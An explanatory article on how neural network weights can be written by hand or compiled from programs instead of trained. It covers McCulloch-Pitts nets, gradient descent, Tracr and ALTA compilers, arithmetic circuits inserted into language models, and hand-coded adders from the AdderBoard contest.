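# Designing neural network weights instead of learning them, and what reverse-engineering trained networks shows

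## What weights are, how training sets them, and what it would mean to design them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into a score for "cat". Its architecture and its weights determine its behaviour. People choose the architecture, which is the plan of how the network's units are connected. The weights (or parameters) are the numbers attached to those connections, and they are almost always set by an optimisation procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well on examples. As a result, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

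The mathematics doesn't require weights to be set by training. A weight is a number in a file, and anyone who knew the right number could type it in, but it is hard to know what that number is.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

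a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation. An input with a positive weight pushes the activation up, one with a negative weight pushes it down, and one with a zero weight has no effect. The bias counts as a weight too. The function *f* can't be a straight line, because a stack of layers would then reduce to a single weighted sum. The usual choice today is ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. An older choice is the threshold, which gives 1 if the total reaches a set level and 0 otherwise.

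Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The number of weights grows quickly with the size of the network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 10 outputs. It has 26,506 weights, including biases. Large language models have billions. While a finished network runs, its activations change with every input but its weights stay the same.

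### A small network set by hand

Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single threshold neuron can compute it. Suppose one did, with weights *v* and *w* and threshold *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* is above zero. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so *v* ≥ *t* and *w* ≥ *t*. But then *v* + *w* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the neuron also switches on when both inputs are 1, where it should be off.

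Two hidden neurons remove the problem. Write [statement] for 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and set

- h1 = [x + y ≥ 1]
- h2 = [x + y ≥ 2]
- output = [h1 − h2 ≥ 1]

| x | y | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network consists of nine numbers, six weights and three thresholds, each chosen for a reason. The neuron h1 detects when at least one input is on, h2 detects when both are on, and the weight of −1 from h2 keeps the output off in that second case.

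These nine numbers are not the only solution. A network of ReLU neurons with h1 = ReLU(x + y), h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1) and output = h1 − 2·h2 gives the same four answers. So we can't infer a network's weights, or even its method, just from knowing what it computes.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, chose every connection this way. In their model, a neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fire and no inhibitory input does, and otherwise stays silent. The wiring never changes. They gave small nets for "or", "and", "this but not that" and a one-step delay, and showed how to nest them, which they called a procedure for "constructing nervous nets to order". They also posed the two problems that still divide the subject, which are calculating what a given net does and finding a net that has a given behaviour. They solved both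 for nets without loops, and noted that any behaviour they could specify can be produced by indefinitely many different nets.

McCulloch and Pitts used a heat illusion as their worked example. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only briefly, and cold if it stays there. They wrote this as two conditions. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then derived the net's wiring from these conditions. The conditions also make the heat neuron fire once when a longer touch ends, although the description they started from includes only a sensation of cold. A reader can find this flaw by hand because every connection in the net has a stated purpose.

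### How training sets weights

The 1943 method starts from a formula for the wanted behaviour, and nobody has one for most of what people now want networks to do. The programming tutorial *Neural Network From Scratch* explains that it is easy to write a rule for the average brightness of an image but very hard to write one for whether the image shows a cat. Examples of cats, however, are plentiful.

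Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, was a neuron that adjusted its own weights from examples. In *Modelwerk*, a series of programming lessons that rebuilds landmark networks, a single neuron learns "and" and "or" but fails on exclusive-or, which the argument above shows it cannot learn. Networks overcame this limit once their hidden layers could be trained with backpropagation, the method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986. In the same lessons, a network with two hidden neurons learns exclusive-or. Early networks were often designed by hand, and according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the link between their weights and their abilities was clear. Trained networks performed much better, but that link was no longer clear, as Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent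 transformers and brain encoding models*.

The standard procedure is gradient descent. It begins with random weights. The network runs on some examples, and a formula, the loss, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Backpropagation is the efficient way of getting all the slopes at once, by working backwards from the output layer by layer. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope,

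w ← w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w),

where η is the step size, and the cycle starts again with new examples.

A network with one weight, output = w·x, shows how this works. Its only training example has input 2 and right answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16, so with a learning rate of η = 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, which gives the right answer, although nobody entered that value. When no right answers are available, as in a game, reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward and uses similar steps to increase the reward.

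Gradient descent needs slopes, and a threshold neuron doesn't provide useful ones, because a tiny change in a weight almost always leaves its output unchanged. Plain gradient descent therefore could not have found the threshold version of exclusive-or, though it can find the ReLU version. A task is *expressible* in an architecture if some setting of the weights performs it, and *learnable* if training finds such a setting. Tasks can be expressible without being learnable, which is one reason why writing weights might be worthwhile.

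The other limit is that the loss scores only the outputs, not whether the weights are tidy or have one job each. A trained network usually spreads its work over all its weights, and *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes the result as a black box in which nobody can explain why any single weight has its value. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand those lines well but do not understand the millions of weights it learns in anything like the same way.

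### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The tutorial *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes setting every weight of a tiny transformer in an evening so that it continues the pattern aabaabaab. The network is small enough to follow from end to end.

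The embedding comes first and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the hand-made network, the vector has eight entries. Five mark the position, two mark whether the letter is a or b, and one is scratch space.

The next part is an attention head, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the head computes three new vectors: a query (what information to look for), a key (what queries are matched against) and a value (the information to pass on). The head scores each query against the keys at its own and earlier positions. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head adds up the values, weighted by their shares. In the hand-made network, the current position and the one before it each get a share of one half. The value is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, so two a's average to 1, and an a and a b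 average to 0. The next letter is b exactly when the last two were both a's, so an average of 1 means b comes next and an average of 0 means a does. A last set of weights turns the average into a prediction of one letter or the other.

The head adds its output to the existing vector. This running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the components so far have added. Researchers can therefore split a transformer's computation into contributions from separate parts. In the toy network, the leftover embedding creates a slight bias towards repeating the last letter, which the tutorial outweighs by scaling the vote up to 1,024.

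Full-size transformers also have MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which the toy lacks. An MLP is an ordinary small network with a hidden layer, and it processes each position separately. Attention brings information to a position, and the MLP then transforms it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers often treat the MLPs as the place where the more abstract processing happens. A language model stacks many blocks of heads and MLPs, which all read from and write to the same stream.

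### Three things people call designing weights

The phrase covers three activities that demand different kinds of knowledge.

*Writing a network from a specification* means starting from what the network should do, devising a method, and setting all the weights to carry it out. The exclusive-or network and the aab transformer are examples. Since November 2026, people have also had language models do this, under the name weight-space programming. The resulting networks look more like hand-made networks than trained ones. Goworek and colleagues found that they have a few large weights where trained networks have many small ones.

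In *compiling*, a person writes the method in a formal language, and a compiler turns the code into weights, much as an ordinary compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, does this for transformers. Its user has to understand the code but doesn't have to look at the weights.

*Editing* changes some of a trained network's weights to alter one behaviour. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) points to methods that find where a GPT model stores a factual association and overwrite it. Fine-tuning also changes a trained network, but it uses more gradient descent, so it is training. Editing requires the least knowledge of the network, because the editor needs to understand only one spot and its effects. Nearly all of the computation still depends on weights set by training, so a successful edit is weak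 evidence that anyone could have designed the whole network.

### Features, circuits and superposition

To edit a weight for a reason, or to copy a trained network's method into a new one, a designer has to know what the trained weights do. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find this out by reverse-engineering trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals.

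The vocabulary comes largely from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a curve here" or "this is a dog's head". Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, such as the wheel and window detectors that feed a car detector. In the exclusive-or network, "at least one" and "both" are features, and the circuit is the entire network.

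Trained networks are rarely so neat. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They also found a clean car detector whose signal, one layer later, is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this *superposition*, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. This works as long as the overlapping features seldom occur together, and it is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones. Superposition makes weights much harder to read. If a neuron that represents five features connects to another that also represents five, the single weight between them serves 25 connections between features at once.

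Anyone can count a network's neurons and attention heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features, by contrast, as "hypotheses about variables used by the model", and Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

### The claim, and the two questions inside it

Lillicrap and Kording write that no useful language exists for describing trained networks. If one did, they write, people could use it to write code that directly constructs a powerful network for recognising images or playing the board game Go, with no learning. This is the closest thing to a classic statement of the natural idea that if we fully understood what a trained network does, we could set its weights ourselves.

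The claim is conditional, and it can disappoint in two independent ways.

Someone could understand a good deal about a trained network and still be unable to write its weights. Understanding here has to mean something other than having the list of trained weights, since anyone with the list could simply copy it. Sharkey and colleagues define it as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach practical goals such as controlling or improving it. An account might establish that certain MLPs act as a table of facts and explain exactly how the lookup works without identifying the facts in it, and building the network requires both. Matching a trained network's behaviour doesn't necessarily show understanding either. Many different networks produce the same behaviour, so a written network that matches a trained one's score may work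 by another method. If it does, the match is no evidence that anybody understood the original.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) notes that one can print a network's parameters and audit them number by number. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this gives people the understanding they would need to design weights for hard tasks, because what such networks learn may not compress into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go, as far as anyone knows, has no such short list, and much of the skill would be missing from any small set of rules. In the work they cite, networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions. They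 attribute this to the world itself, where much of what people know follows from no principle. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song, and a network would have to store each of these facts separately.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is slightly more hopeful. It says that a satisfying description of a given trained network may not exist, but that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activations probably does. Both positions can be right, since a list of 100,000 numbers is much shorter than a list of several million and no easier to grasp. The compression figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it records what had been achieved by 2019 with methods designed to make networks small, not readable. The balloon argument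 is harder to answer, but it applies much more to the stored contents of a network than to the machinery that uses them. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that anyone who thinks this is impossible should look for a proof.

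## Proofs and compilers that turn programs into weights

Lillicrap and Kording start from a trained network and ask whether anyone could have written it. People have had far more success starting from a known method and working out weights that carry it out. Mathematicians have proved that suitable weights exist for almost any task, and compilers now produce them for many tasks with a known algorithm.

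### What the existence proofs establish

The best-known result is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It shows that, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, a network with one hidden layer can match the function to within any chosen margin of error, however small, over the whole range. The theorem assumes weights of unlimited precision and puts no limit on the number of hidden neurons.

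For a function of one input, the weights are easy to write down. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, we can divide the range into ten equal steps and place a threshold neuron at the end of each step, which switches on when x reaches that point. The neuron at 0.3 gets the output weight 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05, which is how much x² rises between 0.2 and 0.3. The output weights of the active neurons add up to the value of x² at the last threshold x reached. The error stays below 0.19 with ten neurons and below 0.02 with a hundred.

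This recipe requires the function's value at every step. For an image of 784 pixels with ten brightness levels each, the grid has 10⁷⁸⁴ points, and someone would have to know the right answer at each one. So the theorem guarantees that weights for recognising cats exist, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find them.

A network that runs once from input to output also does a fixed amount of work, while many algorithms need a number of steps that depends on the input. A recurrent network avoids this limit by using its activations from one step as inputs to the next. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons and fractions as weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

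Their construction packs a whole stack of bits into one activation, *q*. Written in base 4, *q* has the digit 1 for every 0-bit and the digit 3 for every 1-bit. The stack "1, 0", with the top first, becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The neurons clip their totals to the range from 0 to 1, and three weighted sums do everything a stack needs:

- reading the top bit: 4q − 2, which is 1.25 here and clips to 1
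- adding a bit b: q/4 + (2b + 1)/4
- removing the top bit t: 4q − (2t + 1), which gives 0.25 here, the code for the remaining 0

Two stacks can act as the machine's tape, each holding the cells on one side of the reading head. The proof assumes unlimited precision and lets the network run for any number of steps. Each bit on a stack takes up two binary digits of the activation, and an ordinary double-precision number has 53, so a real computer would run out of room after about 26 bits.

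Proofs about transformers require less precision, because a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can use its own text as memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) limits a model that reads *n* tokens and writes *t* more to c·log(n + t) bits per number, where *c* is a constant. For a million steps, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. But the proof uses an idealised form of attention, in which each head splits its attention equally over the positions it picks and gives every other position exactly zero. Softmax can only approximate this.

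*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) builds a given program into the weights of a chain-of-thought transformer, with one group of attention heads for each line of code. Each line's address is stored in the weights as a constant. At every step, all the groups fetch the values their lines would need. They do this in parallel, in the same few layers, so a longer program makes the network wider but not deeper. MLPs then compute the new values. Multiplication and division take several rounds, one for each round of ordinary long multiplication or long division.

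A designer can also write a general interpreter into the weights and supply the program as input. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues did this with a transformer whose output becomes its next input. They compare the input sequence to a punch card that holds both the instructions and the memory. A constant number of layers handles the program counter, conditional jumps and function calls, and each pass through the loop advances the program. The length of the input limits the machine's memory, and something outside the network has to keep the loop going. Earlier proofs had shown that transformers can simulate Turing machines, but Giannou, Rajput and colleagues point out that those proofs gave little idea of how to make a transformer carry out a particular algorithm. *Loom*, a 2026 project, builds on this design with a larger instruction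 set and a C compiler.

### One program, line by line

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav made the translation practical with RASP, a programming language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Every operation in RASP corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. *Select* compares all pairs of positions and marks those that satisfy a condition, as an attention pattern does. *Aggregate* averages a value over the marked positions, as an attention head does when it weights each value by its share of attention and sums the results. The MLPs perform ordinary calculations at a single position.

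Take a program that reports, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_x = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

Lindner and colleagues' compiler, *Tracr* (2023), gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. Suppose the possible tokens are x, a and c, and the input is at most four tokens long. Leaving aside a start marker and a constant, the program needs nine coordinates: three for the token, four for the position, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_x`. Exactly one of the token coordinates is 1, and the position coordinates use the same format. The embedding fills in the token and position coordinates.

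The first line becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. It has one hidden neuron per possible token, which switches on for that token. The output weight to the `is_x` coordinate is 1 for the x neuron and 0 for the a and c neurons.

The second line becomes the part of an attention head that determines which positions attend to which. *Tracr* describes this part as a single matrix, W_QK, which combines the weights for queries and keys. Here the matrix has a row for each query position and a column for each position it could attend to. An entry is a large number, say 100, if the column's position is not later than the row's, and 0 otherwise. Ten of the sixteen entries are therefore 100. In each row, softmax gives equal shares of attention to the positions with 100 and a share of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero, to each of the others.

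The third line becomes the matrix that decides what the head moves, W_OV. It contains a single 1, which reads the `is_x` coordinate and writes the average to `frac_x`. On the input "x a c x" the compiled network computes:

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Shares for positions 1 to 4 | `frac_x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 |
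| 4 | x | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

The compiler must also put these parts in order. In each transformer block, the attention heads come before the MLP, but the head here needs `is_x`, which an MLP computes. So the program takes two blocks, and the first block's head and the second block's MLP do nothing.

Small changes to the program can require more components. Softmax shares always add up to 1, so a head produces averages and can't count directly. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) describes the usual fix, which combines a head with an MLP and uses the start marker as the position to attend to when no tokens are selected. If the marker has the value 1, every other token has the value 0, and the head attends equally to the marker and *n* selected tokens, the average is 1/(n + 1). The MLP can then convert this to *n*.

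The purpose of each non-zero weight in this network is known, which is why researchers also use compiled networks to test interpretability methods. But the network has no coordinate for a fifth position, so it can't process a fifth token.

### Loops, sparse rules and older compilers

A program compiled with Tracr runs through its layers only once, and its lookup tables can become very large. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a new language and compiler.

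ALTA implements loops by giving every layer the same weights, so the network applies one set of instructions repeatedly. It can stop when a variable in the program indicates that the work is done. In the paper's introductory example, each position updates a running odd-or-even flag once its left neighbour has finished, then marks itself as done, so the running result moves one position to the right with each layer.

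ALTA's lookup tables are smaller than Tracr's because ALTA compiles only the rules a program specifies, while Tracr compiles every combination of input values. Suppose an MLP must check whether five letters spell one of a thousand known words. A full table needs a hidden neuron for each of the 26⁵ possible strings, almost 12 million. ALTA turns each rule into one hidden neuron, so it needs only a thousand, one per word. Each neuron switches on when all of its rule's conditions hold, and its output weights write the result.

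ALTA can also express the kind of computer that Giannou and colleagues built, which uses a single instruction, SUBLEQ. The instruction takes three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B, stores the result at B, and jumps to C if the result is zero or less. This instruction is enough to write any program, although the programs are long. According to *ALTA*, the earlier construction took nine layers per instruction and didn't allow a program to change its own instructions. The ALTA version takes three layers, has five attention heads and allows such changes. Its developers checked it with unit tests on simple programs.

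Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that their compiler can reach only a small part of the space of possible weights. It supports little numerical computation and omits the normalisation steps of ordinary transformers. It also can't produce a probability distribution over outputs, which rules out language modelling in the usual sense.

The idea of compiling code into a network is older than transformers. KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik described in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), turned logical rules into starting weights. The rule "C if A and not B" became a neuron with weights of 4 from A and −4 from B, and a bias of −2, so its total input is positive only when A is on and B is off. Training on examples then adjusted these weights to correct rules that were incomplete or slightly wrong.

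*Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) also compiles first and trains afterwards, but for whole programs. Its network controls a simple machine with registers and a memory. Each line of code becomes one row in the controller's weight matrices, and the entries specify the instruction, the two registers it reads and the register it writes. A ten-line program that finds the k-th element of a linked list becomes ten rows. The machine works through the rows in order unless an instruction makes it jump to another row.

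Training in this case was meant to make the program faster. A general method for searching a list has to follow every link, but if an application's lists happen to be stored in order in memory, gradient descent might find a shortcut. Bunel and colleagues built a new compiler for this because older ones, including one for a version of Pascal, turned each step of a program into a precisely arranged group of neurons. Small changes to the weights led to invalid operations, so training couldn't improve the program, even though the original network was correct.

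### Exact machinery in and beside language models

Interest in compiled weights revived in 2026 because language models still make mistakes in long calculations. The usual remedy is to have the model write code that ordinary software runs. Several projects have instead built the machinery for doing the calculations into the weights.

The company Percepta built a transformer that executes programs. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes it as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C can be compiled to. The network takes a program as tokens and writes a record of every step of the program's execution. It is tiny, with 7 layers, 36 coordinates in its residual stream and 18 attention heads. Based on the dimensions in the published code, it has about 63,500 weights, not counting those that depend on the vocabulary.

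The design depends on how the heads look things up. A head has to find the value stored at a given index *i* among everything the network has written so far. Each stored item with index *j* gets the two-number key (2j, −j²), and the query is (i, 1). Their match score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. A search for index 3, for example, scores 8 for index 2, 9 for index 3 and 8 for index 4. Because the keys are points in a plane, a standard geometric method finds the best one in a time that grows with the logarithm of the record's length, so the network doesn't have to compare the query with every key. The formula can't handle overwriting by itself. If a program writes to index 3 twice, the two keys tie, and Tzamos's rule for ties is to take the average, so a working memory needs something extra to favour the latest value.

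Tzamos reports that the transformer generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solves hard Sudoku puzzles with 100% accuracy by running a conventional solver inside the network. These are the company's own figures. The post says in one place that the model "learns" its interpreter and in another that Percepta generated the weights with a compiler. Percepta's code repository supports the second version, since it advertises a tool for compiling programs directly into transformer weights. This transformer only runs programs, so there is no host model to damage.

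In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) compiled arithmetic circuits into two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without gradient descent. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products. When a calculation appears in the text, the circuit supplies the digits of the answer, and the model then resumes generating text.

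Adding a circuit to a trained model is harder than building one in an empty transformer, as Tracr does. Before each layer, the trained model rescales the vector of activations by a factor that depends on all of its entries, and this factor varies more than 250-fold. A circuit that stores the digit 7 as an activation of 7 could therefore read it as 0.7 in one place and 70 in another. Sah proved that no single MLP layer of the type these models use can compute a threshold reliably at every scale, because its output shrinks towards zero along with its input. The circuit therefore stores a reference value of 1 alongside each number. The model multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays correct. The layers have no operation for division, so the compiler approximates it with a sum over many neurons set to exponentially spaced scales.

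The circuits also need somewhere to store their numbers. Sah first tried clearing some of the existing directions in Granite's residual stream. The arithmetic was right 97.5% of the time, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. Adding new coordinates to the 2,560 existing ones left perplexity at 14.3. This fits with superposition in trained networks, which use all their directions.

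| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights added | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| As a share of the host's weights | 0.036% | 0.057% |
| Correct answers before | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Correct answers after | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Same, under the strictest scoring | 90.8% | 99.5% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K), before and after | 73.2%, 74.2% | 75.6%, 76.4% |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens, before and after | 96 ms, 130 ms | 291 ms, 434 ms |

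Sah's headline figure for Granite is higher, at 99.17%, but it is based only on the digits that the circuit produces. The strictest scoring also considers what the model writes next, such as whether it continues a whole number into a decimal. Granite's circuit can also make small rounding errors at the host's usual precision, but at higher precision its own digits were all correct. Neither circuit switched on in any of 11,134 texts that contained no supported calculation. Fine-tuning on 12,800 examples instead raised Granite's score on a separate test from 24.7% to 42.2% and lowered Qwen's from 73.7% to 61.7%, though the run lasted only 400 steps and a longer one might have done better.

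Adding a correct circuit can still make a model less accurate. An early version of the circuit for Granite wrote answers one digit at a time, while Granite's own tokens hold up to three digits. Accuracy on 60 school maths problems fell from 68.3% to 36.7%, even though the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong. Granite misread the unfamiliar tokens, for example as decimals. Sah fixed this by having the circuit group its digits as Granite does.

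Sah's compiler uses only the host model's architecture, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and some typical activation sizes, which it can estimate without running the model. It uses no knowledge of how Granite or Qwen works internally. The compiled circuit is fully understood, but adding it does not help anyone understand the host's billions of existing weights.

Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer adds a complete 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B as extra layers. A later version, QwenPU, can run a small language model that writes stories as a C program on that processor. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) calculate that QwenPU uses about 25,000 of the host model's tokens for each character of the story. Their own system uses one token per character because they compiled the story model directly into the added layers.

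To make that possible, they trained the story model under constraints. Every hidden neuron is a threshold neuron that adds up whole numbers, and two ReLU neurons can reproduce it exactly:

[z ≥ θ] = ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ).

Both terms are 0 if *z* is one below the threshold, and they differ by exactly 1 if *z* is at or above it. The host's number format can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly but only some larger ones, so training also had to keep the sums within a narrow range.

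The story model has 5.7 million non-zero weights and takes up 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its output matched a separate whole-number version of the same model in every 300-character test run. The host model gave the same continuation as before on 15 of 16 test prompts. When asked to decide whether a message called for a story, it was right 56 times out of 60, and its mistakes included sending a question about the Eiffel Tower to the story generator. The combined file takes up 18.1 GB, while 0.8 billion weights at two bytes each would take 1.6 GB. The constrained model also writes worse stories than the one that QwenPU runs. It needs 1.145 bits to encode each character of unseen stories, against 0.894, and the characters in its stories stop being consistent within a few sentences.

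Weights can be designed just to look up facts. The simplest fact-storing MLP has one hidden neuron per fact. For example, a neuron's input weights match the vector for "France" and its output weights produce the vector for "Paris". Owen Dugan and colleagues, in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), designed MLPs that store facts in far fewer weights, and whose capacity grows with size much as it does in trained MLPs. They could change the facts stored in a one-layer transformer by replacing its entire MLP. They also found that MLPs that hold more facts are harder for the rest of a transformer to use.

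### Where the program comes from

Compilers can put a method into weights, but someone has to supply the method. Methods for long multiplication and solving Sudoku were already known, and a processor has a published specification. An MLP written to store facts needs a list of those facts. We don't have a rule for recognising a cat, and a better compiler wouldn't supply one.

*LM²* comes closest to an exception, because it compiles a skill that no one has written down. Chawla and Dhiman trained the story model by gradient descent on 50 million characters of children's stories, and the compiler copied its weights into a new format, which doesn't require understanding how the model works. They can account for every addition the compiled network performs, but that doesn't explain why a particular neuron helps to write a story.

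Recovering a readable program from a trained network would probably be harder than turning that program back into weights. *Learning Transformer Programs* shows how to recover a program on a small scale, by training a specially restricted transformer and then converting it into code. Each MLP has few enough possible inputs for the conversion to list them all in a table, but an ordinary language model's MLPs have far too many.

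## Tasks where written weights can be compared with trained ones

For a few tasks, people have worked out weights that succeed and have also tried to reach such weights by training. These tasks let us check whether a network can learn a solution that we know it can express. They include adding ten-digit numbers, predicting the next step of Conway's Game of Life, and computing parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s).

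### The AdderBoard contest

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, with the same prompt, to train the smallest transformer they could for adding two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. The problem then became a public contest, AdderBoard.

An entry must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time, reading back each token it has written. The code that runs the network must be generic, so entrants can't add a loop that lines up the digits or keeps track of carries. A script tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs of numbers and ten hard cases, such as sums with long chains of carries. A general-purpose learning algorithm finds the weights in the trained category, while entrants work them out themselves in the hand-coded category. Papailiopoulos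 describes a hand-coded entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not gradient descent would find the weights.

On 16 April 2026, the leaderboard's records were 10 parameters for written weights and 62 for trained ones, both with 100% accuracy. Lower figures have appeared elsewhere. In March, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) described a trained adder with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) described a written one with 5, which an AI agent designed in a single eight-minute run that cost $1.05. Both developers report that their networks passed all 10,010 tests.

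The written adders are much smaller than the trained ones, but they have different architectures. The contest doesn't require anyone to train a written design from random weights, so we can't tell from its records whether training would have found the written weights.

### A written adder, step by step

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a 36-parameter design, which the leaderboard credits to the user alexlitz. The network holds the whole sum as a single number and then reads off the digits from left to right, with no part that detects carries.

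The input looks like "7650676663+0149460439=", with zeros in front of shorter numbers. The embedding puts each digit's value in one coordinate and uses other coordinates to mark the start of the text, the plus sign and the equals sign.

The network then needs to know what each digit is worth. One attention head works this out with ALiBi, a standard method that lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Here, the head looks back at the last marker, and each extra step of distance divides the marker's weight by ten. Ordinary softmax would spoil this, because its shares always add up to 1. The design uses a variant that adds 1 to the denominator,

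share = eˣ / (1 + sum of all eˣ),

and sets the scores so low (around −30) that the denominator stays almost exactly 1. The share then shrinks tenfold with every digit, as powers of ten do. The markers are 11 positions apart, so the powers restart correctly for each number.

An MLP multiplies each digit by its power of ten, and a head in the second layer averages the results. Digits of the answer count as negative, so the average is proportional to the part of the sum that the network hasn't written yet. Call this remainder R, and let p be the power of ten for the next digit. The last MLP gives each possible digit d the logit

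−|R − (d + ½)·p|,

which is highest for the digit whose midpoint is closest to R. For 58 + 67, a shorter version of the network would work like this:

| Place, p | Remainder, R | Closest midpoint | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 150 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.5, tied with 4.5 | 5 |

The last digit always produces a tie, so the design has to round up there. In the units column, 8 + 7 makes 15, but the network never has to carry the ten because the total of 125 already includes it. The head produces an average, not a sum, so another head calculates 1 divided by the number of tokens, and the network scales the midpoints by that factor.

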